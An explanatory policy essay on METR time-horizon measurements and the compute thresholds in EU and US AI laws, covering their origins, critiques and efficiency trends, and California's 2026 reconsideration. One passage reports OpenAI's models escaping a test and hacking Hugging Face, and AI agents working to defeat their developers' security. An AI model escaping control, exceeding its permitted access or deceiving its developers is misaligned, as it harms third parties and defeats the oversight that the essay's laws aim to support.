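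Even a tenfold error in the horizons would move a predicted date by only 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the recent rate.

A more basic objection is that long tasks differ from short ones in more than length. The tasks under a minute were single steps, the hour-long ones were small projects, and many of those lasting two to four hours were cybersecurity exercises. A developer that trained its models on such exercises could lengthen their horizons without improving them much at anything else. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each task was for AI, and found that difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

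Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has an even scale, so nobody can tell whether ability itself is growing exponentially. This is a fair reason not to treat a doubled horizon as doubled ability, but people can still forecast a horizon in hours and check the result in the same unit.

### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can check their answers. Real work often has neither feature. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the less messy ones.

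*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. At 80% success, the horizons Naam inferred for the same models from METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had no METR measurements for these models and estimated them from the capabilities index, which adds uncertainty.

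Some of the gap comes from whose time is counted. METR's testers are new to a task, as a new contractor would be. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a newcomer 40 hours might therefore take an insider two to eight. That fits one result from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in which agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. But the difference in familiarity can't account for a 33-fold gap at 80% success.

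Whether the gap is growing matters more for forecasting than its size. If it stayed at 33-fold, real work would trail the chart by five doublings, or about 20 months. A growing gap would make the chart a poor guide to when AI will automate research. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted, but this is four months of data from one company.

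METR's November update addressed the problem by adding tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI got a similar result when it tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

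### Ability without harm or reach

A model's time horizon reflects improvements whether they come from more compute, a better method or more reinforcement learning. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would not stand out on a chart of training compute, but METR's tests would show their abilities.

Directly measuring the length of tasks a model can finish takes more work than calculating its training compute, which a developer can do before building the model. METR needs a working model, about a thousand test runs and at least one to two weeks. Staff also have to check whether the model cheated. METR does not test every release, and its running list had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

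A model's time horizon on software tasks is also a poor measure of how much harm it could do. It doesn't measure whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it would refuse to try. It also doesn't account for how many people use the model or what they let it control. METR publishes horizons only for public models, so the chart leaves out any unreleased models that AI companies are using internally.

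## How the compute thresholds in AI law were chosen

Lawmakers wanted to identify the most capable AI models before developers released them, and preferably before they built them. Developers can calculate training compute in advance, so governments adopted it as a proxy for dangerous capability. The main thresholds are 10^25 FLOP in Europe and 10^26 FLOP in the United States.

### What the rules say

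| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties began in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
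| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 and more than $100 million of compute | Write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework (January 2025) | 10^26, for models whose weights are not public | Get a licence to export the weights to most countries | The Commerce Department withdrew it in May 2025 |
| California SB 53 (September 2025) | 10^26, with a higher tier above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents; in the higher tier, also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
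| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 and more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | "Large frontier developers", California's term for its higher tier | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The compute thresholds in Executive Order 14110 were to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria (Federal Register, 2023). The order also required companies to report any computing cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

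A model above the European threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which places extra duties on its developer, but the developer can contest the presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The developer may argue in the same notice that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also impose those duties on a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

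California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) has no such exceptions in either direction. It targets catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The revenue tier places most of the duties on companies with high revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) had argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that such laws should cover large developers instead of particular models. California combined the two approaches, so a small company that trains a very large model has only the lighter duties.

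### Why 10^25 and 10^26

The executive order did not explain why it set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal commentary, points to a prominent paper from July 2023, three months before the order, that gave the same figure as an example of a simple rule for identifying potentially dangerous models.

GPT-4, the largest well-known model of the time, had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the American threshold of 10^26. Training compute was growing four- or fivefold a year, so the largest models would reach the threshold a little over a year after GPT-4's release, and it was therefore meant for the next generation. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported crossing it (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

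Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, justified leaving out existing models by saying that testers had already checked publicly released models for highly hazardous abilities, and that the evidence showed many of them could not cause critical harm (*When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press article reprinted by KSL). This supports a threshold above the models of 2024, but it doesn't show that danger begins at 10^26 operations rather than at three times as many.

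SB 1047 required training to use more than 10^26 operations and the compute to cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at $70 million, using an optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip. At that price, a developer could have used 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. At $2.50 an hour, and with the chips running less efficiently, 10^26 operations would cost about $175 million, so the bill would have applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. As computing became cheaper, the cost condition would eventually have raised the effective compute threshold without an amendment.

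In Europe, negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 before settling on 10^25 in December 2023. The lowest would have covered models trained with a 300th of GPT-3's compute. That month, the European Commission's question-and-answer document *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) said that 10^25 captured the most advanced models, "namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and likely Google DeepMind's Gemini". The Commission reasoned that these models could pose systemic risks and that nobody yet understood their capabilities well enough.

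Fortune (2023) reported that experts thought only GPT-4 would automatically qualify under the threshold. Hacker (2023) complained that the threshold was too high because it covered so few models. By July 2024, the developer of Inflection-2 had officially reported that the model crossed it, and outside estimates put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above it too. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, adds Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download.

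Both main thresholds were therefore defined relative to the best models of 2023. The European one was just below GPT-4's training compute, and the American one was comfortably above it. Much of the tenfold difference between them comes from whether each government wanted to cover existing models or only future ones, rather than from a disagreement about risk.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler begin their defense of compute thresholds with a chain of correlations. More training compute lowers a model's loss, models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if people misuse them or rely on them too heavily. Each correlation is imperfect, so they call compute a very crude proxy for risk, but they prefer it to the alternatives for practical reasons.

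A developer can estimate a model's training compute from its planned size and the amount of training data, so a law can require protection against theft while the model is still in training. The company that rents out the chips can check the total from its own records without seeing the model or the data. Developers also can't easily evade the threshold, because with the same methods, less compute produces a worse model. A threshold based on test scores would be easier to evade, because a developer could make a capable model do badly on a known test.

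Training cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024 and one of 10^26 about $70 million, more than most universities and start-ups can afford. A compute threshold therefore exempts small developers without the law having to define them.

Because the measure is so crude, Heim and Koessler would not use it alone to decide which safeguards a model ultimately needs. They think a developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the government and examine the model closely, and the results should then determine the safeguards. Some precautions, such as protecting the model from theft, could begin at the threshold, provided the developer may drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the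 EU to assess their systemic risks. Heim and Koessler would not apply a compute threshold to most AI rules, such as those on copyright or biased hiring software.

### The trends a fixed number needs

A fixed compute threshold remains a useful filter only while several trends continue. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that the approach depends on scaling laws continuing to hold. They thought methods outside pretraining could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but they did not expect these methods to let a model overtake one pretrained with vastly more compute. They recommended counting only pretraining, partly because later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. This advice was quickly outdated once reinforcement learning became a major source of new abilities.

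Compute thresholds also work only if algorithmic efficiency improves slowly enough for officials to keep up. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better methods had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls 16-fold in three years, or 216-fold at the sixfold annual rate that Epoch AI later estimated. A model that needed 10^26 operations in 2023 would need about 6 × 10^24 in 2026 at the first rate and 5 × 10^23 at the second, both below even the European threshold.

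The exemption for small developers depends on the price of computing. According to a figure cited by Heim and Koessler, the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continues, the cost of a $70 million training run will fall to about $9 million in a little over six years. Many more organisations will then be able to train the same models, which will pose the same risks.

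Heim and Koessler also relied on rapid growth in training compute when they played down the lack of a standard way to count it. If the compute used in the largest training runs quadruples every year, frontier models soon exceed the threshold by so much that a counting error hardly matters. But if developers can stay at the frontier without using more compute, as Anthropic's 2026 models suggest, many important models may be so close to the threshold that a twofold difference in the count could decide whether the law applies.

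The laws already differ in which compute they include. The EU includes compute used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model, while California includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total under California's law is 1.2 × 10^26, which is over its threshold, whereas Heim and Koessler's method gives 8 × 10^25, which is under.

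### The objections from Hooker and Cohere

In July 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's nonprofit research division, published the best-known critique of compute thresholds. She wrote that thresholds "as currently implemented are shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) gave policymakers advice based on her argument.

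Cohere mainly objects that the relationship between compute and capability is unstable. Cleaner data, better model designs, fine-tuning and access to tools can make a model more capable without a matching increase in training compute. Cohere gives the example of Falcon 180B, which ranked below Llama-3 8B on a public leaderboard despite having more than 20 times as many parameters.

Training compute also depends on the amount of text, though, and the smaller model, Llama-3 8B, learned from about 15 trillion tokens, compared with about 3.5 trillion for Falcon 180B. By the usual formula, Falcon used 3.8 × 10^24 operations and Llama 7 × 10^23, a fivefold difference. The example still supports Cohere, but less strongly than the models' sizes suggest. Cohere also gives a weaker example, in which Google used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images in 2012, and other researchers did the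 same task a year later with two processor cores and four graphics chips. A graphics chip performs far more operations a second than a processor core, so the number of chips is a poor guide to how many operations either group used.

Cohere also objects that risk depends on a model's training data, its safeguards and how people use it, as well as on its capability. It contrasts compute thresholds with those for low birth weight, where clear evidence links the measure to harm. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face similarly told the Associated Press that a widely used product could do more damage than a larger experimental model and still escape California's proposed rules.

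Cohere also warned that developers might game the threshold, and that nobody had settled how to count operations. Fortune and the Associated Press both mistakenly described the thresholds, which count total operations, as operations per second, a speed far beyond any existing computer.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of compute thresholds. They argue that a threshold only has to select models for closer examination, and that tests can correct its mistakes. This is a good reply when the threshold catches a harmless model, especially in Europe, where the developer can contest the presumption. But the reply is weak when the threshold misses a dangerous model, since nobody has to test it. The European Commission can designate such a model if it finds out about it. California's law gives no one that power, so it does not cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations,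 however capable.

The European rule also requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as look for them, so it goes further than a filter. Heim and Koessler hoped that the codes of practice accompanying the law would match the risk-reduction measures to test results.

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned, much like Hooker, that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. The threshold was evidently more acceptable when it led mainly to disclosure. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which supported SB 1047, conceded that the thresholds did not capture exactly what people wanted, but he did not think this was a good reason to do nothing.

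### Who can change the numbers

Almost everyone who supported compute thresholds expected them to change, but officials can't tell from efficiency trends alone whether to raise or lower them. The threshold has to fall as methods improve if the law is meant to cover models above a fixed level of capability, but it should rise with the largest training runs if the law is meant to cover only the leading models. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that a definition based on a fixed level of risk would eventually include models far behind the state of the art. Better safeguards, or evidence that certain models are harmless, would also be reasons to raise the threshold.

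Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to update the order's criteria regularly. The department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but never finalized them, so the interim threshold stayed in place until Trump revoked the order.

The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Heim and Koessler think the mention of hardware may reflect a misunderstanding, because cheaper operations do not make a model trained with 10^25 of them any more capable. The Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law, but the European Parliament and the member states have at least three months to object. The Commission has said it could change the number or add other thresholds, and its research centre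 has been studying the question. As of April 2026, its guidance still gave the threshold as 10^25 operations.

The Commission was able to change another threshold faster because it appears only in non-binding guidelines, not in the law. In spring 2025 it proposed 10^22 FLOP as a rough test of whether a model counts as "general-purpose", a status that brings lighter duties such as publishing a summary of the training data. By July it had raised the figure tenfold to 10^23, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows in a comparison of the two versions. The Commission says this much compute is typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large dataset, which works out at about 17 trillion tokens.

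California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions in SB 53. The recommendations do not themselves change the threshold. In making them, the department must aim to keep the definition focused on the frontier of AI development and consider whether developers can tell before training if it covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour keeping training compute as the measure, even if another would track danger better.

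The AI Diffusion Framework had the only threshold designed to adjust automatically. It exempted any closed model that was less powerful than the best model with publicly available weights, even if the closed model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. The 1990s supercomputer controls had a similar floor, since there was little point in restricting something that buyers could get elsewhere. The exemption was never used, because the largest open model when the framework appeared, Llama 3.1 405B, had been trained with about 4 × 10^25 operations, and the Commerce Department withdrew the framework days before companies had to comply.

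Other automatic rules would also have problems. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run. If Grok 4 is still the largest, with about 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25. But one company could raise it for everyone by training an enormous model, and regulators would need to know about secret runs. Another proposal is to measure "effective compute", which multiplies the actual operations by the improvement in methods since a base year. Regulators would then have to choose an estimate of how fast methods improve. The nine-month doubling and Epoch AI's sixfold annual rate give results that differ by a factor of more than 13 after three years. Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to use the measure until researchers agree on how to calculate it.

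The federal government has since tried an approach without a compute number. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to identify "covered frontier models" with a classified test of their hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such a test measures one of the dangers directly, without a forecast of algorithmic efficiency, but it requires a working model, and developers may decline to take part.

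## How the compute thresholds have held up

A compute threshold fixed in law will eventually cover dozens of models that are no longer remarkable if developers keep enlarging their training runs, and it will miss models as capable as the ones lawmakers had in mind if training methods improve. The American and European thresholds date from late 2023, so there are now three years of evidence on both problems.

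### Too many models

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Kumar and Manning began with the total computing power used for AI work. Data on past training suggested growth of 6.3-fold a year, while a detailed outside analysis gave 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight and arrived at 4.1-fold, though they call the weighting subjective. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, leaving the rest for research and serving customers. Then they divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017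 to 2023.

In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used 90% of the training compute, and models in the next tenfold range down used 8.6%. Each range used about ten times as much compute as the one below it, but its models were also about ten times larger, so each range held roughly the same number of models.

The median forecast for the top range is 14 to 16 new models a year. This implies that roughly 15 new models a year exceed a given threshold for every factor of ten between that threshold and the largest run. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, the annual number of new models above the threshold rises by about ten each year, which is why Kumar and Manning expected the counts to accelerate.

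The rule can also be used to estimate how many models would exceed each threshold if the largest training run stopped growing. The largest publicly known run is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the frontier stayed there, about 25 new models a year would exceed Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and about 10 would exceed the American threshold of 10^26. By the end of 2028 the totals would be roughly 125 and 40. The European total is comfortably inside its forecast interval, but the American total is just below its own, so the American forecast will hold only if training runs keep growing.

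Nobody can check the forecast precisely, because developers seldom disclose training compute and outsiders have to guess it. After Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10^26 FLOP, Vladimir Nesov concluded in backslashN's LessWrong thread that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below that threshold, and possibly Opus 5 as well. Nesov had earlier guessed that such models used three times that amount. By the rule above, about 20 models would have passed 10^26 by now, so moving four or five of them below the threshold is a large correction.

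The number of models also differs from the number of regulated models. Kumar and Manning point out that some models will never be sold in Europe or the United States, and that some only make images or video, so the count could be too high. It could also be too low, because companies that modify a large model may have duties of their own, and the database behind the forecast leaves out models that attracted little notice.

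Growth in the number of models above the threshold matters most in Europe, where developers must notify officials of each model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and meet safety duties for it, and where officials need enough staff to read what developers send. In California, most of the duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and each of these companies publishes a single safety framework regardless of how many models it has.

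### Too few

Estimating algorithmic efficiency means comparing models built years apart that differ in design, data and size at once. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. The 95% range was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by Ho and a different group of colleagues, used benchmark scores instead of loss and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year.

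Some of the gap between threefold and sixfold is real, because benchmark scores capture gains from reinforcement learning and loss does not. But the sixfold figure could be too high if developers used a large model to train a smaller one and nobody counted the large model's compute.

It could also be too low. Suppose analysts compared a recent model with one two years older and overstated the recent model's compute by a factor of four, about the size of Nesov's error with Opus. A true twelvefold annual gain would then look sixfold.

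*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) finds that efficiency has improved much more slowly for small models than for large ones, so no single rate applies at every size. The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the main improvements on small models and added what other research had found, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain. Much of the rest came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over the older design grows with the amount of compute. This is a problem for compute thresholds because they depend on how small a model can be and still have a particular ability.

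The effect on a fixed number is easy to calculate. Take a capability that required 10^26 FLOP when the American executive order appeared at the end of October 2023. After 3.1 years, with an efficiency gain of g per year, it requires

10^26 / g^3.1

| Gain per year | Compute needed in December 2026 | Falls below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (most that the small-model tests explain) | 3 × 10^25 | 2029 |
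| 1.8-fold (low end of the 2024 estimate) | 1.6 × 10^25 | autumn 2027 |
| 3-fold | 3 × 10^24 | late 2025 |
| 6-fold | 4 × 10^23 | early 2025 |

At $2.50 an hour for an H100 chip, the original run would cost about $175 million. The same capability would now cost about $6 million at the threefold rate and $700,000 at the sixfold rate. How far the American threshold has slipped depends on the rate used, but it has slipped by at least a factor of three at every rate.

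This slippage does harm only if the capability is dangerous, and in 2023 nobody had shown that danger began at 10^26 operations. Opus 4.5 is a more concrete case. If Nesov is right, it has always been below the American threshold, yet METR estimated that it could finish software tasks that take a person 5.3 hours, compared with 3.5 minutes for GPT-4.

A fixed threshold can cover one model and miss another of the same ability because the first was built earlier and less efficiently. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the European threshold. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could now match it with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a thirtieth of that threshold.

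### Computing after training

None of these laws counts the compute used to run a finished model. A model can often do better by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and keeping the best. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023) that using 10 to 100 times as much compute on each answer could make up for roughly a tenfold cut in training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could then come close to the performance of one trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, though each answer would cost more.

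Price limits this weakness in the threshold. Someone may pay a hundred times more for one difficult answer, but few companies could serve millions of customers at that price. The weakness is therefore worst for rare, valuable tasks, which may well include cyberattacks.

Kumar and Manning already assume that the share of compute going to research and to running models rises from 60% to 70%. backslashN worries about the consequences for treaties. The Plan A proposal would let researchers publish better methods freely, on the theory that governments could monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, governments would have to monitor far more clusters.

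### California reconsiders

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The incident was the first serious test of SB 53, California's law, and had little to do with calculating compute. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law had not covered the incident. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had opposed.

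The problem is more likely the law's definition of a reportable incident than a compute threshold set too high. Loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in at another company's servers could easily meet neither condition, and lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have changed that.

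Such gaps also limit what legislators can learn from SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law was meant to generate evidence about AI risks that could guide later laws. Every serious incident outside its scope leaves legislators with less of that evidence.

Governor Newsom ordered a review in September. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked to defeat their developers' security. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. Its main recommendations, as listed in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), were these:

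- The state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more kinds of safety incident, and the state should be able to order an emergency shutdown.
- The state should have the power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

The wider reporting duty addresses the Hugging Face problem more directly than a new compute threshold would. Baseline standards for every company would also make it less important whether a model is above or below the threshold.

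On December 7, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, place evaluators inside the companies and strengthen enforcement. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *RTFB* that the bill carries out the review's recommendations and in some places goes further.

### The dispute over 10^25

The 10^25 FLOP threshold was already controversial in Washington by June, when Anthropic (2026) published a framework for regulating advanced AI, written mainly for the federal government. The framework would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic acknowledged that the compute needed for dangerous models might fall, and that a threshold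 based on capability might then make more sense.

In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes the company as saying the bill represents the June framework. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.

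Critics attacked Anthropic's AI safety bill from both sides. Safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the bill reached too far. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30 he added that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 behind leading models, and that the costs would be harder for small developers to bear than for large ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed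 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

The hundredfold gap is plausible for the largest runs. Grok 4's training compute was 50 times 10^25 FLOP, and someone may have trained a larger model without disclosing it. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than ten times 10^25 FLOP, if they exceeded it at all, and some of them advanced the frontier. Sacks measured the frontier by compute, but a good share of the most capable models are much closer to the proposed threshold.

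The claim about start-ups has little support as long as the bill keeps the financial test. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies that would meet both the compute threshold and the financial test. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $17 million at $2.50 per GPU-hour, so a well-funded start-up could afford one. It would still be exempt unless it also had $500 million in AI revenue or a billion-dollar research budget.

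Sacks did write "eventually", and the rule could spread to software companies that adapt large models whose weights are public. California counts the compute used to train the original model as well as the compute a company uses to modify it. Under a similar rule, a firm with $500 million in AI revenue could pass 10^25 after doing very little training of its own. European guidelines avoid most such cases by treating a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. An American bill could do the same. Sacks's objection fits the European law better than Anthropic's proposal, because Europe's threshold of 10^25 has no revenue condition.

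The evidence supports Anthropic's argument for a threshold below 10^26 FLOP, but not for 10^25 in particular. If Congress wanted to cover the capability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, the threshold would now have to be about 3 × 10^24 at the threefold rate. For the handful of companies that meet the financial test, a 10^25 threshold would mainly change which of their models are covered. A 10^26 threshold excludes most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, many of which would probably be covered at 10^25.

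### Revising the number on a schedule

Revising the thresholds regularly is the easiest fix, since it keeps the same measure and lets officials correct their mistakes. In the hindcasts of technology costs, forecast errors grew with the number of years ahead, which also supports regular revision.

AI methods improve faster than most of those costs fell, so thresholds have to be revised often. If a threshold is meant to track a fixed capability and efficiency rises sixfold a year, the threshold will be six times too high just before each annual review. With quarterly reviews, it would be about 1.6 times too high. A legislature can't make revisions that often, so an agency would have to make them.

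Legislators are reluctant to let officials update compute thresholds without new legislation. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer through rulemaking, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the enacted law provides only for yearly recommendations to the legislature. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and AB 1 was introduced more than three weeks before that date.

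The supercomputer controls show that problems can arise even when officials have the authority to change the thresholds. The US government left the civilian threshold unchanged for three and a half years, then raised it 27-fold over the next two and a half, partly because of a bad forecast of which servers would become common. Congress also required a six-month wait before the notification level could rise. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls sixfold a year, it falls by more than half during a wait of that length.

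A schedule can also depend on a forecast. Germany's solar law set fixed yearly cuts, which failed to match the real fall in panel prices. An AI threshold that fell automatically by a factor of three each year would have the same weakness. If the true rate were a factor of six, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years.

### A threshold tied to the largest runs

Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. Because that number would not grow every year, an agency could plan its staffing around it.

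The United States and Japan once used a similar rule, keeping a list of the ten or so fastest supercomputers. Such a rule never goes out of date, but it covers the leaders whether or not they are dangerous. A model would also stop being covered when a competitor trained a much larger one, even though the model itself had not changed.

One unusual system can also distort such a rule. In 2017, the cutoff for examining language models would have depended on AlphaGo Zero, a system that played Go.

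Tying the threshold to the largest run has another drawback, which has become visible only since 2025. If nobody has passed Grok 4, the threshold would not have changed since July of that year, while the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen about fivefold at the threefold annual rate, or twelvefold at the sixfold rate. A relative threshold solves the problem of too many models, but it misses just as much as a fixed one when developers improve their methods instead of enlarging their runs.

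### Revenue and research spending

Accountants already measure revenue and research budgets, and neither number goes out of date when someone finds a better training method. A rule based on them can cover everything a large developer does, including models that it uses only internally and models trained with modest compute. Such a rule also exempts most start-ups.

Choosing the figure is still a matter of judgement. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* gave annual revenue of about $100 million, or research or capital spending of about $1 billion, as examples of where to set the limit. By June 2026 the company was suggesting a revenue figure of $500 million.

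The higher figure would have missed Anthropic in 2023. Josh You estimates that the company spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure that year, so its research spending was probably under $1 billion. Its revenue was well below $500 million. Yet Anthropic was already at the frontier, and Amodei told the Senate that year about tests of whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon.

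The 1990s export rules considered the buyer as well as the machine, setting a lower limit for military buyers, and some exporters broke them. With AI, the greater weakness of this approach is that it can leave out developers with no revenue, such as state laboratories and volunteers who release modified models. As efficiency rises, more of these developers will be able to train models that only the richest companies can train now.

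A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, is meant to close some of these gaps by using many criteria, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, $500 million in annual AI revenue or research spending, more than 500 AI employees, and training compute above an adjustable threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A separate requirement concerns the capability of the company's AI systems. The valuation and fundraising criteria would cover a well-funded laboratory before its first product. But if a company were near several of these limits, both it and the state would have a hard time working out whether the law applied.

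### Measured capability

Testing what a model can do addresses the risk most directly. It requires no estimate of algorithmic efficiency, and it detects gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The federal order of June 2026 uses this approach for hacking capabilities.

Time-horizon measurements are imprecise in the range where a rule would need them to be precise. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66, so regulators could not have determined whether a law that applied above 24 hours covered that model. By contrast, when a developer trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, no plausible counting error would put the total below 10^26.

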